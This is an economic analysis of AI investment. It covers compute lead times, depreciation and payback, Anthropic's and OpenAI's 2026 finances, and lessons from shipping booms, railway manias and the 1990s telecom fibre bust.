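The dates fit several successive causes better than a single one. Reasoning models raised the indices in 2024 while OpenAI's pretraining made little progress. AI assistance and other changes in research probably account for much of Anthropic's gain since late 2025, and the loss of OpenAI's models fell sharply when the company returned to pretraining. The rates in the last column can't be averaged because there is no fixed way to convert between units of loss, index points and doublings of task length.

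There is strong evidence that models have kept improving, even in the least favourable results. A ratio of 1.1 for Anthropic, or a straight line on WeirdML, still means that models improve each year at least as fast as before. Progress has likely also accelerated moderately on programming, mathematics and other tasks with checkable answers. There is much less evidence that this acceleration extends to work without clear answers, where progress appears slower in Naam's figures.

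That conflict matters to investors because developers can show rapid gains on benchmarks, but customers pay for work in their own offices and laboratories. If usefulness there grows more slowly than index scores, revenue may arrive later than forecasts based on the indices suggest, even though the models are improving as fast as their developers say.

The record also provides little evidence of what would happen with less money. Companies increased their spending on chips, staff and research throughout these years, so the figures support premise 2 only when spending is rising. METR's finding that Anthropic sped up without faster growth in training compute gives some hope that progress depends less on ever larger training runs. But Anthropic's training compute was still growing, and its researchers were using more AI than ever.

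## Why AI investment needs patience: lead times, payback and depreciation

Anthropic usually books its computing capacity 12 to 18 months in advance, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. So much of the compute that supported its rapid progress in 2026 had been ordered at least a year earlier, when the company was far smaller and could not know how well its models would sell. By November 2026 it had committed about $895 billion to future spending, nearly all of it on computing power, equipment leases and data centres.

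Premise 3 combines two claims, that the inputs take years to arrive and that developers are slow to recover the money they spend on them. Either can be true without the other. A developer might wait three years for a data centre and then recover its cost quickly, or get its chips immediately and never recover the money.

### From a signed contract to a paying customer

A developer that needs more compute first signs a contract for it, and the size of the order largely determines how long it then has to wait. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, from September 2025, gives these estimates:

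| What the developer needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Purchased chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A new data centre | About $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| A major upgrade of a chip factory | About $30 billion | 2 years |
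| A new chip factory | About $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Lead times vary widely between projects. Elon Musk's company xAI built Colossus, a data centre with over 100,000 chips, in 122 days. Meta's Hyperion site, which will draw more than 1.5 gigawatts of power, has a lead time of four to five years. The largest US power plants have taken two to six years to build. Epoch AI chose an estimate near the low end because it expects demand from AI companies to overcome some of the usual obstacles.

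A developer can order chips during construction, and large orders arrive in stages. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a deal in which investors are lending $34.5 billion to buy TPUs, Google's specialised AI chips, for Anthropic's use. The lenders expect to pay out the loan in about 16 instalments over a little more than a year, as the equipment arrives.

One late data centre can hold up the rest of an AI investment. In November 2025 the cloud company CoreWeave said an outside developer had fallen behind schedule on an important data centre, and gave investors a weak revenue forecast the same day, according to SiliconANGLE's *CoreWeave’s stock wavers on data center delay and lower revenue forecast* (2025). Its revenue had just risen 134% in a year, so the weak forecast was probably not due to a lack of customers.

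Once the chips are running, pretraining a frontier model takes another three to four months, by the usual outside estimates. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* reports that training runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year. Training compute has grown 4.8-fold a year since 2020, and longer runs account for about a third of that growth. But runs much longer than a year seem unlikely. When developers reach that limit, they will need 4.8-fold annual growth from their hardware to keep up the same pace, up from about 3.4-fold, and will depend even more on assets with long lead times.

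Reinforcement learning and safety testing follow pretraining. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, according to the model's system card (its safety documentation), and released it seven months later. Developers have become faster since then. By gw's estimate, five or six months passed in 2026 between OpenAI's Spud and GPT-6.2.

Together, these stages mean that a developer that commits to a very large new site might wait two and a half to four years for its first revenue from a model trained there. Chips that serve existing models can earn revenue as soon as they are running. But serving paying customers made up at most 27% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. At least 66% went to training, research and internal use, which bring in revenue only later, if they lead to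 better models.

### Larger projects rest on weaker evidence

A longer lead time forces a developer to forecast further ahead, and errors in a growth forecast compound. Suppose a company knows only that its sales will grow between twofold and fourfold a year. Its highest forecast for six months ahead is 1.4 times its lowest. The ratio rises to 4 at two years and 32 at five years. A company that rents chips by the week can adjust its order as sales change, but one that orders a data centre two years ahead has to sign a contract based on a single forecast from that range.

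Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that a company would destroy itself if it bought compute to match forecast revenue and the forecast was off by only a year. Anthropic's annualised revenue, which is recent sales extended to a full year, was about $10 billion at the start of 2026 and had been growing tenfold a year. At that rate it would reach $1 trillion by the end of 2027, and a company counting on this might order $1 trillion of compute a year for five years. If revenue then came to only $800 billion, Amodei said, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy. If revenue grew fivefold a year instead, it would reach $250 billion, a quarter of the annual compute bill.

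Amodei guessed that AI would match a "country of geniuses" within one to three years, but he was much less sure how soon customers would pay for it. Large revenues might follow within a year or two, or conceivably five. On his account, a developer could go bankrupt even if its models improved on schedule, which is the situation conclusion A describes. He had a reason to stress this danger, since he was explaining why Anthropic had bought somewhat less compute than some competitors.

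Buying too little computing capacity is also costly. Observer's *Dario Amodei’s Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026) notes that Anthropic loses sales if capacity arrives late and pays for idle computers if customers arrive late. So far it has had too little capacity. Hindustan Times reports that demand exceeded Anthropic's capacity in the third quarter of 2026, and that the company bought $5 billion of short-term compute at much higher prices than under its long-term contracts.

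Epoch AI expects investors to handle the uncertainty by funding a tenfold increase in compute, seeing what it earns and then deciding on the next, rather than paying for a thousandfold increase at once. But each tenfold increase takes about a year longer to build than the last, so investors also wait longer for evidence. OpenAI's compute was probably worth more than $15 billion in 2025 and was growing 2.2-fold a year. On that trend, a trillion-dollar cluster would exist around 2030, but Epoch AI puts the date around 2035 because of the longer lead times.

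This five-year delay depends on a rough estimate. In the same article, Epoch AI also gives a figure of eight months per tenfold increase and considers four months plausible. The delay would also shrink if investors could judge a project before it opened, for example by using benchmarks that predicted a model's earnings.

Spending has not slowed yet. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimated that compute spending was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, faster than the earlier 2.2-fold rate. But the computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, so the two companies are probably taking a growing share of the supply, which they can't do indefinitely. These spending figures are also a weak test of the forecast, because spending in 2026 largely reflects contracts the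 companies signed earlier.

### What a year's delay costs

The payback period is the time an investment takes to earn back its cost. If a site costs $60 billion and earns $16 billion a year after running costs, its payback period is 60/16, or 3.75 years.

This simple measure treats a dollar in four years' time as equal to a dollar today, although today's dollar could earn a return in the meantime. Discounting corrects for the difference. At a discount rate of 10%, $1.10 a year from now is worth $1 today, and so is $1.21 two years from now. If the site earns money for five years, its net value today in billions of dollars is

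V = −60 + 16/1.1 + 16/1.1² + 16/1.1³ + 16/1.1⁴ + 16/1.1⁵

The five payments are worth $60.7 billion today, so the project gains $0.7 billion and roughly breaks even.

Now suppose the power connection comes a year late. The owner has already bought the chips, and they will still be obsolete at the end of year five, so the site loses a fifth of its working life. By comparison, an asset that has the same price but lasts 20 years, such as a power plant, needs to earn only about $7.05 billion a year to break even. The table shows the net value of both projects.

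| Asset | On time | One year late | Two years late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-year chips, $16 billion a year | +$0.7 billion | −$13.9 billion | −$27.1 billion |
| 20-year asset, $7.05 billion a year | 0 | −$6.4 billion | −$12.2 billion |

A one-year delay pushes back every payment by a year, which costs about $5.5 billion in either case. It also removes one year of use, worth about $9 billion today for the chips but less than $1 billion for the long-lived asset, because that year would have come two decades later. If the chips start two years late, they earn only $48 billion in total, which is less than their price even without discounting.

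If all goes well, the 20-year asset requires more patience from investors because it takes eight and a half years to pay back. Short-lived chips pay back sooner but leave investors less time to recover from a mistake.

Most of the loss comes from buying chips before the site can use them. Suppose $45 billion of the $60 billion is for chips, and the owner can wait to buy them until the building is ready. If the chips then work for a full five years, a one-year delay leaves the project only $0.8 billion short. Staged payments, like those in Anthropic's TPU deal, give lenders some of this protection. Other contracts put the loss on the supplier. For example, the cloud company Nscale can bill Anthropic only for capacity that it has delivered and Anthropic has accepted, according to Tom's Hardware.

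### How long a chip stays useful

Depreciation is the loss of an asset's value over its life. In company accounts, the owner usually spreads the purchase price over the years it expects to use the asset. A $60 billion set of chips costs $12 billion a year if the owner assumes a five-year life, but $20 billion a year if it assumes three. The assumed life also determines whether the project in the example is worth building, because the project loses about $20 billion with three years of use and gains about $10 billion with six.

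Investors and chip makers disagree about how long AI hardware lasts. In November 2025 Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against the US housing market before the 2008 crisis, accused large technology companies of inflating their profits by overestimating how long the hardware lasts. He argued that Nvidia releases new products every two to three years. Nvidia replied that its customers spread the cost of its chips over four to six years because they use them for that long.

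Part of the disagreement is about what "useful life" means. A chip may still work in its fifth year but earn far less than in its first, because newer chips do the same job more cheaply. If compute became 1.4 times cheaper each year, as Gundlach and colleagues assume for chips, the site's revenue would drop from $16 billion in its first year to about $4 billion in its fifth. The project would lose about $23 billion even if every chip kept working. While compute is scarce, owners can charge more for old chips than this calculation implies. A fall in demand could therefore reduce the chips' value just as their owners lost customers.

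The lengths of recent contracts are more consistent with AI chips lasting five years or more than with two or three. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic is leasing TPU equipment through Broadcom for five years, and that its contract for Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips at Nscale runs into 2033. Buildings last longer than chips, and Fluidstack, which provides data centres for Anthropic, has rented one site for ten years with options to extend by another ten, according to Epoch AI.

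A contract is only indirect evidence, though, because it mainly determines who loses if the chips become obsolete early. Anthropic can't leave the Broadcom leases unless there is a default, so it might have to keep paying for outdated equipment. The lenders would lose money only if Anthropic stopped paying, and their terms suggest that they take this risk seriously. Lenders on the largest part of the TPU loan, who have priority and a guarantee from Broadcom, accepted 5.75% interest. Those who would be repaid last, who have no guarantee and depend more on the chips' resale value, required 8.5%.

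### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic published detailed accounts in late 2026 as it prepared to sell shares to the public for the first time. They contradict the claim that spending on compute is slow to pay back, at least for the compute Anthropic has already paid for. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that the company's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, about 13 times as much as a year earlier, while its compute and infrastructure costs rose a little more than fourfold. Tom's Hardware reports that each dollar of compute brought in $0.40 of revenue in early 2025 and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers, or 66 cents after marketing and fees to sales partners.

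Anthropic has also spent little of its investors' money. By June 2026 it had raised $141.1 billion and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, a difference of $9.4 billion, according to figures quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Its cash flow in the first half of 2026 was positive, at $3.9 billion.

Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter, to $17.0 billion, after growing by 144% in the second. Growth of 47% a quarter would still more than quadruple revenue in a year. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the second quarter. It would have made an operating profit without a one-off $2 billion charge for a programme that matches donations, but the underlying business also became less profitable. Sacra, a private research firm, reports that the operating margin without stock pay and donations fell from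 19% to 15%, and revenue per dollar of compute fell to $1.70, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO*.

Anthropic's net loss for the quarter was far larger, at $23.3 billion, but net losses are a poor guide to whether its models are profitable. Most of the company's net loss for the year so far came from convertible notes, which are debt that investors can exchange for shares. When the company's value rises, the notes also gain value, and Anthropic has to record the increase as a loss.

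Premise 3 applies much better to what Anthropic has promised to buy. About $70 billion of its commitments fall due within 12 months, and it had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, so it can cover the coming year, but later bills will be larger. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest contracts will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the capacity. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year, too little to pay that bill. To keep earning $1.70 per dollar of compute, it would need about $175 billion in annual revenue.

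Observer reports that Anthropic forecasts revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion in 2028. The plan works if that forecast is right and the revenue arrives at about the same time as the chips. If revenue grew 50% a year, far below the recent rate, it would reach $175 billion in a little over two years. If the chips arrived well before then, Anthropic would need its savings or new investors to cover the difference.

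Anthropic has limited room to cut its planned spending. By September 2026 it had disclosed $518 billion of that spending to investors, and about 80% was either impossible to cancel or payable whether or not it used the capacity, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. The largest exception is a contract with SpaceXAI for Nvidia chips, which will cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. Either side can end it with 90 days' notice once the initial periods finish in early 2027. Cancelling it would cut Anthropic's estimated annual bill by about a third.

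Anthropic's rapid growth therefore resolves the worry about its past spending, but not about its commitments. Investors needed little patience in 2026 because the company's revenue grew faster than its costs. The company has now signed contracts on the assumption that revenue will keep growing quickly for several more years.

### Whether each model pays for itself

AI companies often defend their losses by arguing that each model is profitable on its own. Amodei gave Patel an example with simplified numbers. A model costs $1 billion to train. The following year it brings in $4 billion and costs $1 billion to run, so it makes $2 billion in profit over its life. That same year, the company spends $10 billion training the next model and loses $7 billion overall. "Each model makes money, but the company loses money," he said. Once training budgets stopped growing so fast, the company would become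 profitable.

*Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) tests this argument on OpenAI's GPT-5. It counts all of OpenAI's sales from August to December 2025, when GPT-5 was the company's main model, because OpenAI doesn't publish separate accounts for each model. Revenue was about $6 billion, and the computing needed to serve users cost about $4 billion, which left a gross profit of $2 billion. Salaries, marketing and administration used up roughly all of that.

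OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before it released GPT-5. If GPT-5 earned back $2 billion every four months, it would have taken ten months to recover that spending, even without counting salaries and marketing, but OpenAI replaced it after four. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken GPT-5's base model within three months. A model can therefore lose its commercial value much faster than the chips it runs on, although those chips can then run its successor.

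The calculation is only illustrative, as Sevilla and colleagues acknowledge. Research cannot be neatly assigned to a single model, and some of the work on GPT-5 will also have helped later ones. But counting only four months of research was cautious, because including the earlier work on reasoning models would have made GPT-5 look less profitable.

Anthropic's more recent accounts support Amodei's argument better. In the first half of 2026, the company had about $10.8 billion left after serving customers, paying partner fees and marketing its products. That is more than the $7.3 billion it spent on compute in all of 2025, including compute for training and research, though the comparison leaves out researchers' salaries.

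OpenAI was still far from this position in 2026. Its revenue rose from $5.7 billion in the first quarter to $6.7 billion in the second, but its operating loss grew from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter*. It lost about $1.84 for every dollar of second-quarter revenue, although the loss includes share-based staff pay, which doesn't use cash. Revenue has since grown to an annualised rate near $50 billion, as PYMNTS reports, or nearly twice the second-quarter pace. Even so, OpenAI depended far more than Anthropic on investors willing to wait.

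The two companies sell similar technology, so their results must differ largely because of how they use and sell it. One difference is the number of free users. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that OpenAI spent about $4 billion on computing for free users in 2025, 40% to 50% of what it spent on running models. Based on figures from Tom's Hardware, free users accounted for at most about a fifth of Anthropic's equivalent cost in the first half of 2026. OpenAI may eventually earn money from its free users through advertising or subscriptions, but until then it has to pay for their computing.

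### Whose money can wait

Patient capital is money whose owner can wait years for a return and is not forced to withdraw when prices fall. Google can pay for AI research with the profits of its advertising business, and Amazon and Microsoft also have large businesses that don't depend on AI models. These companies can survive a data centre delay that would bankrupt a start-up. They can also guarantee a start-up's payments, which can persuade others to invest.

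Anthropic has already benefited from outside financing. In November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, it announced plans to invest $50 billion in computing infrastructure in the United States. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion in loans for the project, including $34.5 billion for chips and $15.2 billion for five data centres. Lenders arranged much of this before Anthropic's revenue jumped in 2026. Broadcom guaranteed most of the chip loan, and Google promised to cover some losses if Fluidstack stopped paying rent on the data centres. Both have a commercial reason to take these risks because they benefit when customers use more of Google's TPU chips.

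Epoch AI concludes that a lack of finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth. This is good evidence against the idea that investors will fund only projects that pay back quickly. But the deals depend on guarantees from two rich suppliers, who have to decide how much risk to take as the projects grow. The loans also require regular payments whether or not Anthropic's customers have arrived, although lenders can't demand their money back just because investors have become pessimistic.

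A developer's own cash only partly protects it from compute shortages, because its suppliers may depend on outside financing. Some of Anthropic's suppliers need loans or guarantees from other companies before they can buy chips and expand. According to Shetti and Basil's *La croissance du chiffre d'affaires d'Anthropic ralentit*, Anthropic warned in its November filing that if this support disappeared or became more expensive, its suppliers might deliver capacity late, raise the price, cut the amount or provide none. Anthropic could then run short of compute even with more than $100 billion in the bank.

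## Why money for AI comes in waves

In August 2025, The Irish Times' *Brace for a crash before the golden age of AI* put spending on data centres by Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta at $750 billion for 2025 and 2026 combined. By the second half of 2026, a Turkish news report, Yeni Akit's *Yapay zekâ yatırımları teknoloji devlerini fiziksel varlık yarışına soktu*, estimated $760 billion for the same four companies in 2026 alone. The later figure covers all their capital expenditure, but most of the growth is for AI. Investment in AI grew much faster than people had expected. Premise 4 implies that it could also fall quickly, for reasons that have little to do with the models.

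Economists have studied such reversals in single start-ups, in whole industries and across the economy. In some of their explanations, investors abandon a project that is as good as ever, while in others they leave because builders have produced too much of something useful and its owners will earn less.

### Investors who expect other investors to leave

Financing risk is the risk that later investors refuse to fund a project even though its prospects have not worsened. *Financing Risk and Innovation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2017) presents a mathematical model of a start-up that raises money in stages. Each stage can end in failure, a sale, or an unclear result, in which case the start-up needs money to try again. The investors in the model are rational and well informed, and together they have enough money for every worthwhile project, so neither panic nor a shortage of money can explain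 financing risk in the model.

Suppose the values behind one of the paper's charts are in millions of dollars. Each attempt costs $100 million and has a 50% chance of attracting a buyer, a 20% chance of failing and a 30% chance of needing another attempt. A buyer would pay $300 million for a company that could otherwise raise more money, but only $100 million for one that couldn't, because that company has no alternative to selling. The chance that investors will still be willing to fund the next stage is 80% in a good market and 20% in a bad one. Investors discount the next stage's money by 10%.

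| | Good market | Bad market |
|---|---|---|
| Expected price if a buyer appears | $260 million | $140 million |
| Value today of a possible sale | $118 million | $64 million |
| Value today of a possible second attempt | $5 million | $1 million |
| Cost of the first attempt | $100 million | $100 million |
| Net value | +$23 million | −$35 million |

The technology is equally likely to work in both columns, but the first investor's forecast of what later investors will do is enough to turn a good investment into a bad one. Later investors make the same calculation, so in a bad market they stay away too, and the pessimistic forecast proves correct.

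Only some companies depend on the state of the market for funding. With the other values unchanged, investors would never fund the company if its good-market price were below $250 million and would always fund it if that price were above about $600 million. A developer whose sales grow as fast as Anthropic's did in early 2026 may be above the upper limit. One that loses more than a dollar for every dollar of revenue, as OpenAI did in the same period, is more likely to be between the two limits.

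Fear of losing later funding creates financing risk among rational investors only if the expected shortage reduces what a project is worth now. Suppose a $1 investment has a 50% chance of paying $4, and anyone can try again for another $1 if it pays nothing. The first attempt is worth $2, so an investor should pay for it even if nobody will fund a second. The next investor should reason the same way, so the fear is unfounded. In the model, the expected shortage reduces the project's value by weakening the company's position in a sale. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf mention other ways this can happen, such as employees starting to look for safer jobs and customers postponing their orders.

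An investor with $200 million, enough to pay for both attempts, doesn't solve the problem. After the first attempt in a bad market, the second would still be a poor investment, so this investor would stop too. In the model, only an investor who can pay for attempts indefinitely avoids this problem. At a 10% return, that takes $1 billion if each attempt costs $100 million.

Investors can instead promise the second payment in advance. In the example, this adds about $16 million to the project's value in a good market, as long as investors can cancel the promise if the technology fails. Contracts for new kinds of research rarely define failure clearly enough for that, and managers usually prefer to carry on. If the company would spend the second $100 million regardless, the 20% chance of wasting it costs about $18 million in present value, and the promise is no longer worth making.

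The most experimental projects therefore get the least protection. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf compare a coal power station, which investors can fund in full because they know it will work, with a refinery for a new biofuel, whose technology must first be proven in a pilot plant. In AI, a data centre with a reliable tenant and a long lease resembles the power station, while a new laboratory with an untested research idea resembles the refinery.

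The model shows how a change in market mood could leave a sound project without funding, as conclusion A requires, even if no one acts foolishly. It doesn't explain why markets change from good to bad, because the researchers assumed that the change comes from outside the model. It also doesn't cover companies that can pay for their own research, which have supplied much of the money for AI.

### Builders who overlook their rivals

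Dry bulk shipping, which carries goods such as ore and grain, provides unusually good evidence of how an industry builds too much. Greenwood and Hanson (2015), in *Waves in Ship Prices and Investment*, found that when ships were earning a lot, owners paid high prices for used ships and ordered many new ones. Buyers at those times went on to earn poor returns.

Greenwood and Hanson attribute this to two mistakes. Owners expect an increase in demand to last longer than it does, and they underestimate how much their competitors will also respond to it. Owners then pay too much, order too much and are disappointed.

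A small error about rivals' orders can produce a large surplus. In a made-up example, ten shipowners have ten ships each, and demand grows enough to employ 20 more. If each owner correctly expects the other nine to order 18 ships in total, each orders the remaining two. If each expects the other nine to order only 15, each orders five. Lowering each forecast by three ships therefore raises the industry's total order from 20 ships to 50, and a fleet of 150 competes for work that needs 120.

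Because ships take time to build, owners can order too many before the mistake shows. Until the new ships arrive, the old ones keep earning high profits, which seem to confirm that the industry needs more. *Time to Build and Fluctuations in Bulk Shipping* (Kalouptsidi, 2014) examined these delays, taking into account that they lengthen when many owners order at once. It found that ship prices were higher with the delays than they would have been with immediate delivery.

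AI computing shares several of these features. Shortages like Anthropic's in 2026 drive up the price of computing power, which gives a cloud company good reason to order more capacity. But its competitors see the same prices, and large new sites take years to open. Current shortages and high profits are therefore weak evidence against overbuilding. In Greenwood and Hanson's data, ordering was heaviest when earnings were high.

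AI also differs from shipping in ways that reduce the danger. Demand for computing has been growing several times faster than demand for cargo space ever does, so it could absorb a surplus sooner. Chips lose their value within years, whereas a surplus ship can depress prices for much longer. A company can also use idle chips to train models, although this brings in no revenue until the resulting model does.

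A surplus of computing power would harm the companies that own it much more than those that rent it. If prices fell, a developer with cash could train larger models for the same money. Overbuilding can therefore end an investment boom without ending progress, at least for developers not paying for too much capacity under fixed contracts.

### Installation, crash and deployment

The economic historian Carlota Perez argues more broadly that booms and crashes are a normal part of how an economy adopts a major technology. *Technological roots and structural implications of the double bubble* (Perez, 2009) identifies five technological revolutions since 1771, each of which takes half a century or more to spread. In the first two or three decades, the installation period, companies experiment with the technology and investors pay for new infrastructure such as canals, railways or data networks.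 This period ends in a bubble and a crash. After governments have reformed finance, a calmer deployment period follows, in which the rest of the economy learns to use the technology and infrastructure left from the boom.

Perez argues that bubbles begin with a justified belief in what engineers can build, based on years of experiments. For example, a canal company could be confident of connecting two rivers, but not of finding enough traffic to pay for the canal. Early successes attract more money than good projects can use, and investors begin buying shares to resell at a higher price rather than for their dividends. In the late 1990s, technology companies grew from 12% of the value of the US stock market to 35% in about three years, while profits outside the financial sector hardly rose.

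This account complicates premise 4. Infrastructure often has to cover most of a country before it is useful, so it needs a lot of money early and earns returns late. Perez argues that impatient investors nevertheless fund these networks through their pursuit of quick gains. A shareholder who plans to sell next year doesn't mind that a railway will take 20 years to pay for itself, as long as someone else will buy the shares. Long projects can therefore get money from investors with short horizons during a boom, but that money depends on other investors being willing to buy the shares later.

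The theory fits AI less neatly. Wladawsky-Berger (2024) quotes Perez's view that AI belongs to "a larger, more mature technological revolution" that began half a century ago. Perez dates the start of the information revolution to 1971 and the end of its installation period to the crashes of 2000 and 2008. Those dates put the AI boom in the deployment period, which the theory expects to be calm. The Irish Times instead places AI in the installation period, with a crash still to come, and quotes Perez as saying, "I have not seen a golden age happening without a crash."

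If installation can last 50 years and end in two or three crashes, the theory can't help predict when the next crash will come. It also rests on five cases that differ a lot. For example, one had several bubbles in different countries. Its more useful claim is that a technology can work well and later transform the economy, even though many of its investors lose their money.

### The fibre boom of the late 1990s

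American telecommunications companies are the best-documented recent case. New technology and new regulation set off a large investment boom in 1997 and a sharp bust in 2000, according to Couper, Hejkal and Wolman (2003), in *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications*. In between, forecasts for the industry were highly uncertain and proved very inaccurate. Companies spent much of the money on networks of optical fibre, thin strands of glass that carry data as light.

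Many builders relied on a false figure for growth in demand. An industry representative quoted by the Richmond Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, remembered officials saying that the internet was doubling every 90 days, and said that "capital was readily available". Andrew Odlyzko, a former AT&T researcher, thinks internet traffic may have grown that fast in 1995 and 1996 but then doubled only about once a year, according to Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery*. WorldCom, a long-distance carrier, was still repeating the 90-day figure in 2000.

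Traffic that doubles every year grows 16-fold in four years, while traffic that doubles every three months grows about 65,000-fold. Anyone who planned a network in 1997 assuming the faster rate would have overestimated traffic in 2001 by a factor of about 4,000.

According to a presentation by Odlyzko, the length of fibre in US long-distance networks grew only fivefold between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001, less than internet traffic did. But better equipment allowed each fibre to carry far more data, so capacity grew much faster than length, which made the surplus worse. Odlyzko summarised this as "technology successfully met the challenge posed by unrealistic business plans". AI developers could have a similar problem if chips and algorithms improve faster than customers find uses for them.

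#### What it cost

In June 2002, the Los Angeles Times (2002) put the investment in new telecom networks at roughly twice what the federal government had spent on the interstate highways in 50 years. The companies building the networks had accumulated nearly $300 billion in debt. According to testimony to the House Financial Services Committee, telecom companies had raised more than $2 trillion from banks and bondholders since 1996. These figures probably don't conflict, since the $2 trillion includes money raised for purposes other than new networks.

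Much of the new fibre had no traffic. Deseret News' *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines*, from June 2001, gives the best-known estimate, that 95% of lines were idle. Carriers objected, with some merit, that a fair measure should leave out dark fibre, which has no equipment attached. Lightwave's *Is too much fiber not enough?* explains that engineers design networks for the busiest moments and generally want to add capacity once peak use reaches 70%. Companies also don't plan to fill every fibre in a cable before they lay another.

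Some of the new routes were counted more than once, because companies swapped and leased capacity. *Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001* separates the routes each company owned from those it shared, and concludes that companies swapped and leased too much but did not build too many physical networks. The 95% figure therefore exaggerates the waste.

The fall in prices is harder to dispute. Deseret News cites a phone company's example in which the price of a ten-year contract for a line carrying nearly 600 conversations fell from $12 million in 1999 to $1.8 million. Morgan Stanley Dean Witter estimated that bandwidth prices could fall 60% in 2001, after similar declines the year before. A company that had borrowed based on the 1999 price needed to sell almost seven such contracts to earn what it had expected from one. Even if the networks were not too large for the long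 run, they were far too expensive for the revenue that arrived in time to pay the debts.

Bankruptcies followed. A January list in the Los Angeles Times (2002) includes Winstar, with $4.9 billion in assets, and 360networks, with $5.6 billion, both of which failed in 2001. Global Crossing, with $22.4 billion, failed in January 2002. Williams Communications had also gone bankrupt by the time WorldCom collapsed later that year. The Los Angeles Times considered small network operators the most vulnerable because they had borrowed heavily and had too few customers.

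#### What happened to the technology

Internet use kept growing through the crash. Odlyzko points out that total revenue from telecom services also continued to rise and that wireless was booming. The collapse hit equipment suppliers, which had depended on a burst of investment that could not last. An observer who watched only equipment sales or share prices in 2002 might have concluded that the technology had reached its limits, which is the mistake described in conclusion B.

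Later users benefited from the surplus fibre. Duke University's *Caution and Opportunity* credits the fibre investments with dramatically lowering the cost of internet access, although many never made a profit for their investors. But some of the fibre went unused. *Communications of the ACM* describes miles of cable from the 1990s that nobody ever connected, even as companies lay new lines. Investors had put much of that cable where later customers didn't need it enough to use it.

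AI investment would leave behind less durable assets. Fibre can go unused for a decade and still work, but today's chips would probably be obsolete by then. The buildings, power connections, published research and trained models would last, though a model loses most of its commercial value once a better one appears.

#### Railways for comparison

Britain's railway boom was larger relative to the economy than AI spending is now. Perez cites estimates that railway investment peaked at 7% of national income in 1847, when it made up nearly 55% of the country's gross fixed investment. US output is a little over $30 trillion a year, so AI-related spending of around $700 billion in 2026 would be about 2% of that, even if all the spending took place in the United States.

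Some railway companies without profits paid dividends to existing shareholders out of money from new ones. This made the companies look profitable, but the payments could continue only while new money came in. The crash of 1847 ended the boom, but according to Perez, the railways then supported the growth of the Victorian economy.

### How far AI now depends on outside money

For most of the AI boom, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon and Meta could pay for data centres from their own profits. This put them in a much stronger position than the fibre companies. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf predict that research will be much steadier at companies that fund themselves than at start-ups.

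By 2026 this protection was weakening. The largest cloud companies' combined free cash flow, the cash they generate after paying for capital expenditure, fell from $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025 to $7 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to estimates from the broker Jefferies in Business Today's *AI boom's hidden bill*. Jefferies expected it to fall to −$12 billion in the third quarter.

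Spending forecasts have also risen quickly. Analysts raised their average estimate of five companies' 2026 spending from $485 billion to $730 billion in six months, according to a July Reuters analysis in Khaleej Times' *AI investment boom puts Big Tech's free cash flow under pressure* (2026). TradingPedia's *AI Infrastructure Drives Hyperscaler Spending* (2026) reports the bank Citi's 2027 forecast for three of these companies, and Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports one by the research firm TrendForce that includes Chinese companies.

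| Estimate | Companies counted | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khaleej Times | Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Oracle | $730 billion | |
| Yeni Akit | Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta | $760 billion | |
| TradingPedia | Alphabet, Amazon, Meta | | $801 billion |
| Telecompaper | Five US and four Chinese companies | $957 billion | over $1.5 trillion |

Citi's forecast leaves out Microsoft, which spent $37.5 billion in the last quarter of 2025. If Microsoft kept spending at that rate, the four largest companies would together spend about $950 billion in 2027. All these figures include some spending unrelated to AI, because the companies don't report AI spending separately.

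According to the Reuters analysis, analysts expect the five companies' yearly cash flow from operations to grow by about $340 billion between 2025 and 2027 and their yearly capital expenditure to grow by about $534 billion, or $1.57 for each additional dollar of cash flow. Citi expects Alphabet, Amazon and Meta each to have negative free cash flow in both 2027 and 2028, but regards this as a deliberate response to strong demand rather than a sign of distress.

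The companies differ widely in how much of their spending they can fund from their own cash flow. Amazon's cash flow from operations rose 30%, to $148.5 billion, in the 12 months to March 2026, but only $1.2 billion was left after investment. At that time Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta could still pay for their dividends and share buybacks out of free cash flow. Oracle could not cover its investment, because in the year to May 2026 it generated $32 billion from operations and spent $55.7 billion on capital expenditure. It planned to raise $45 billion to $50 billion from lenders and shareholders.

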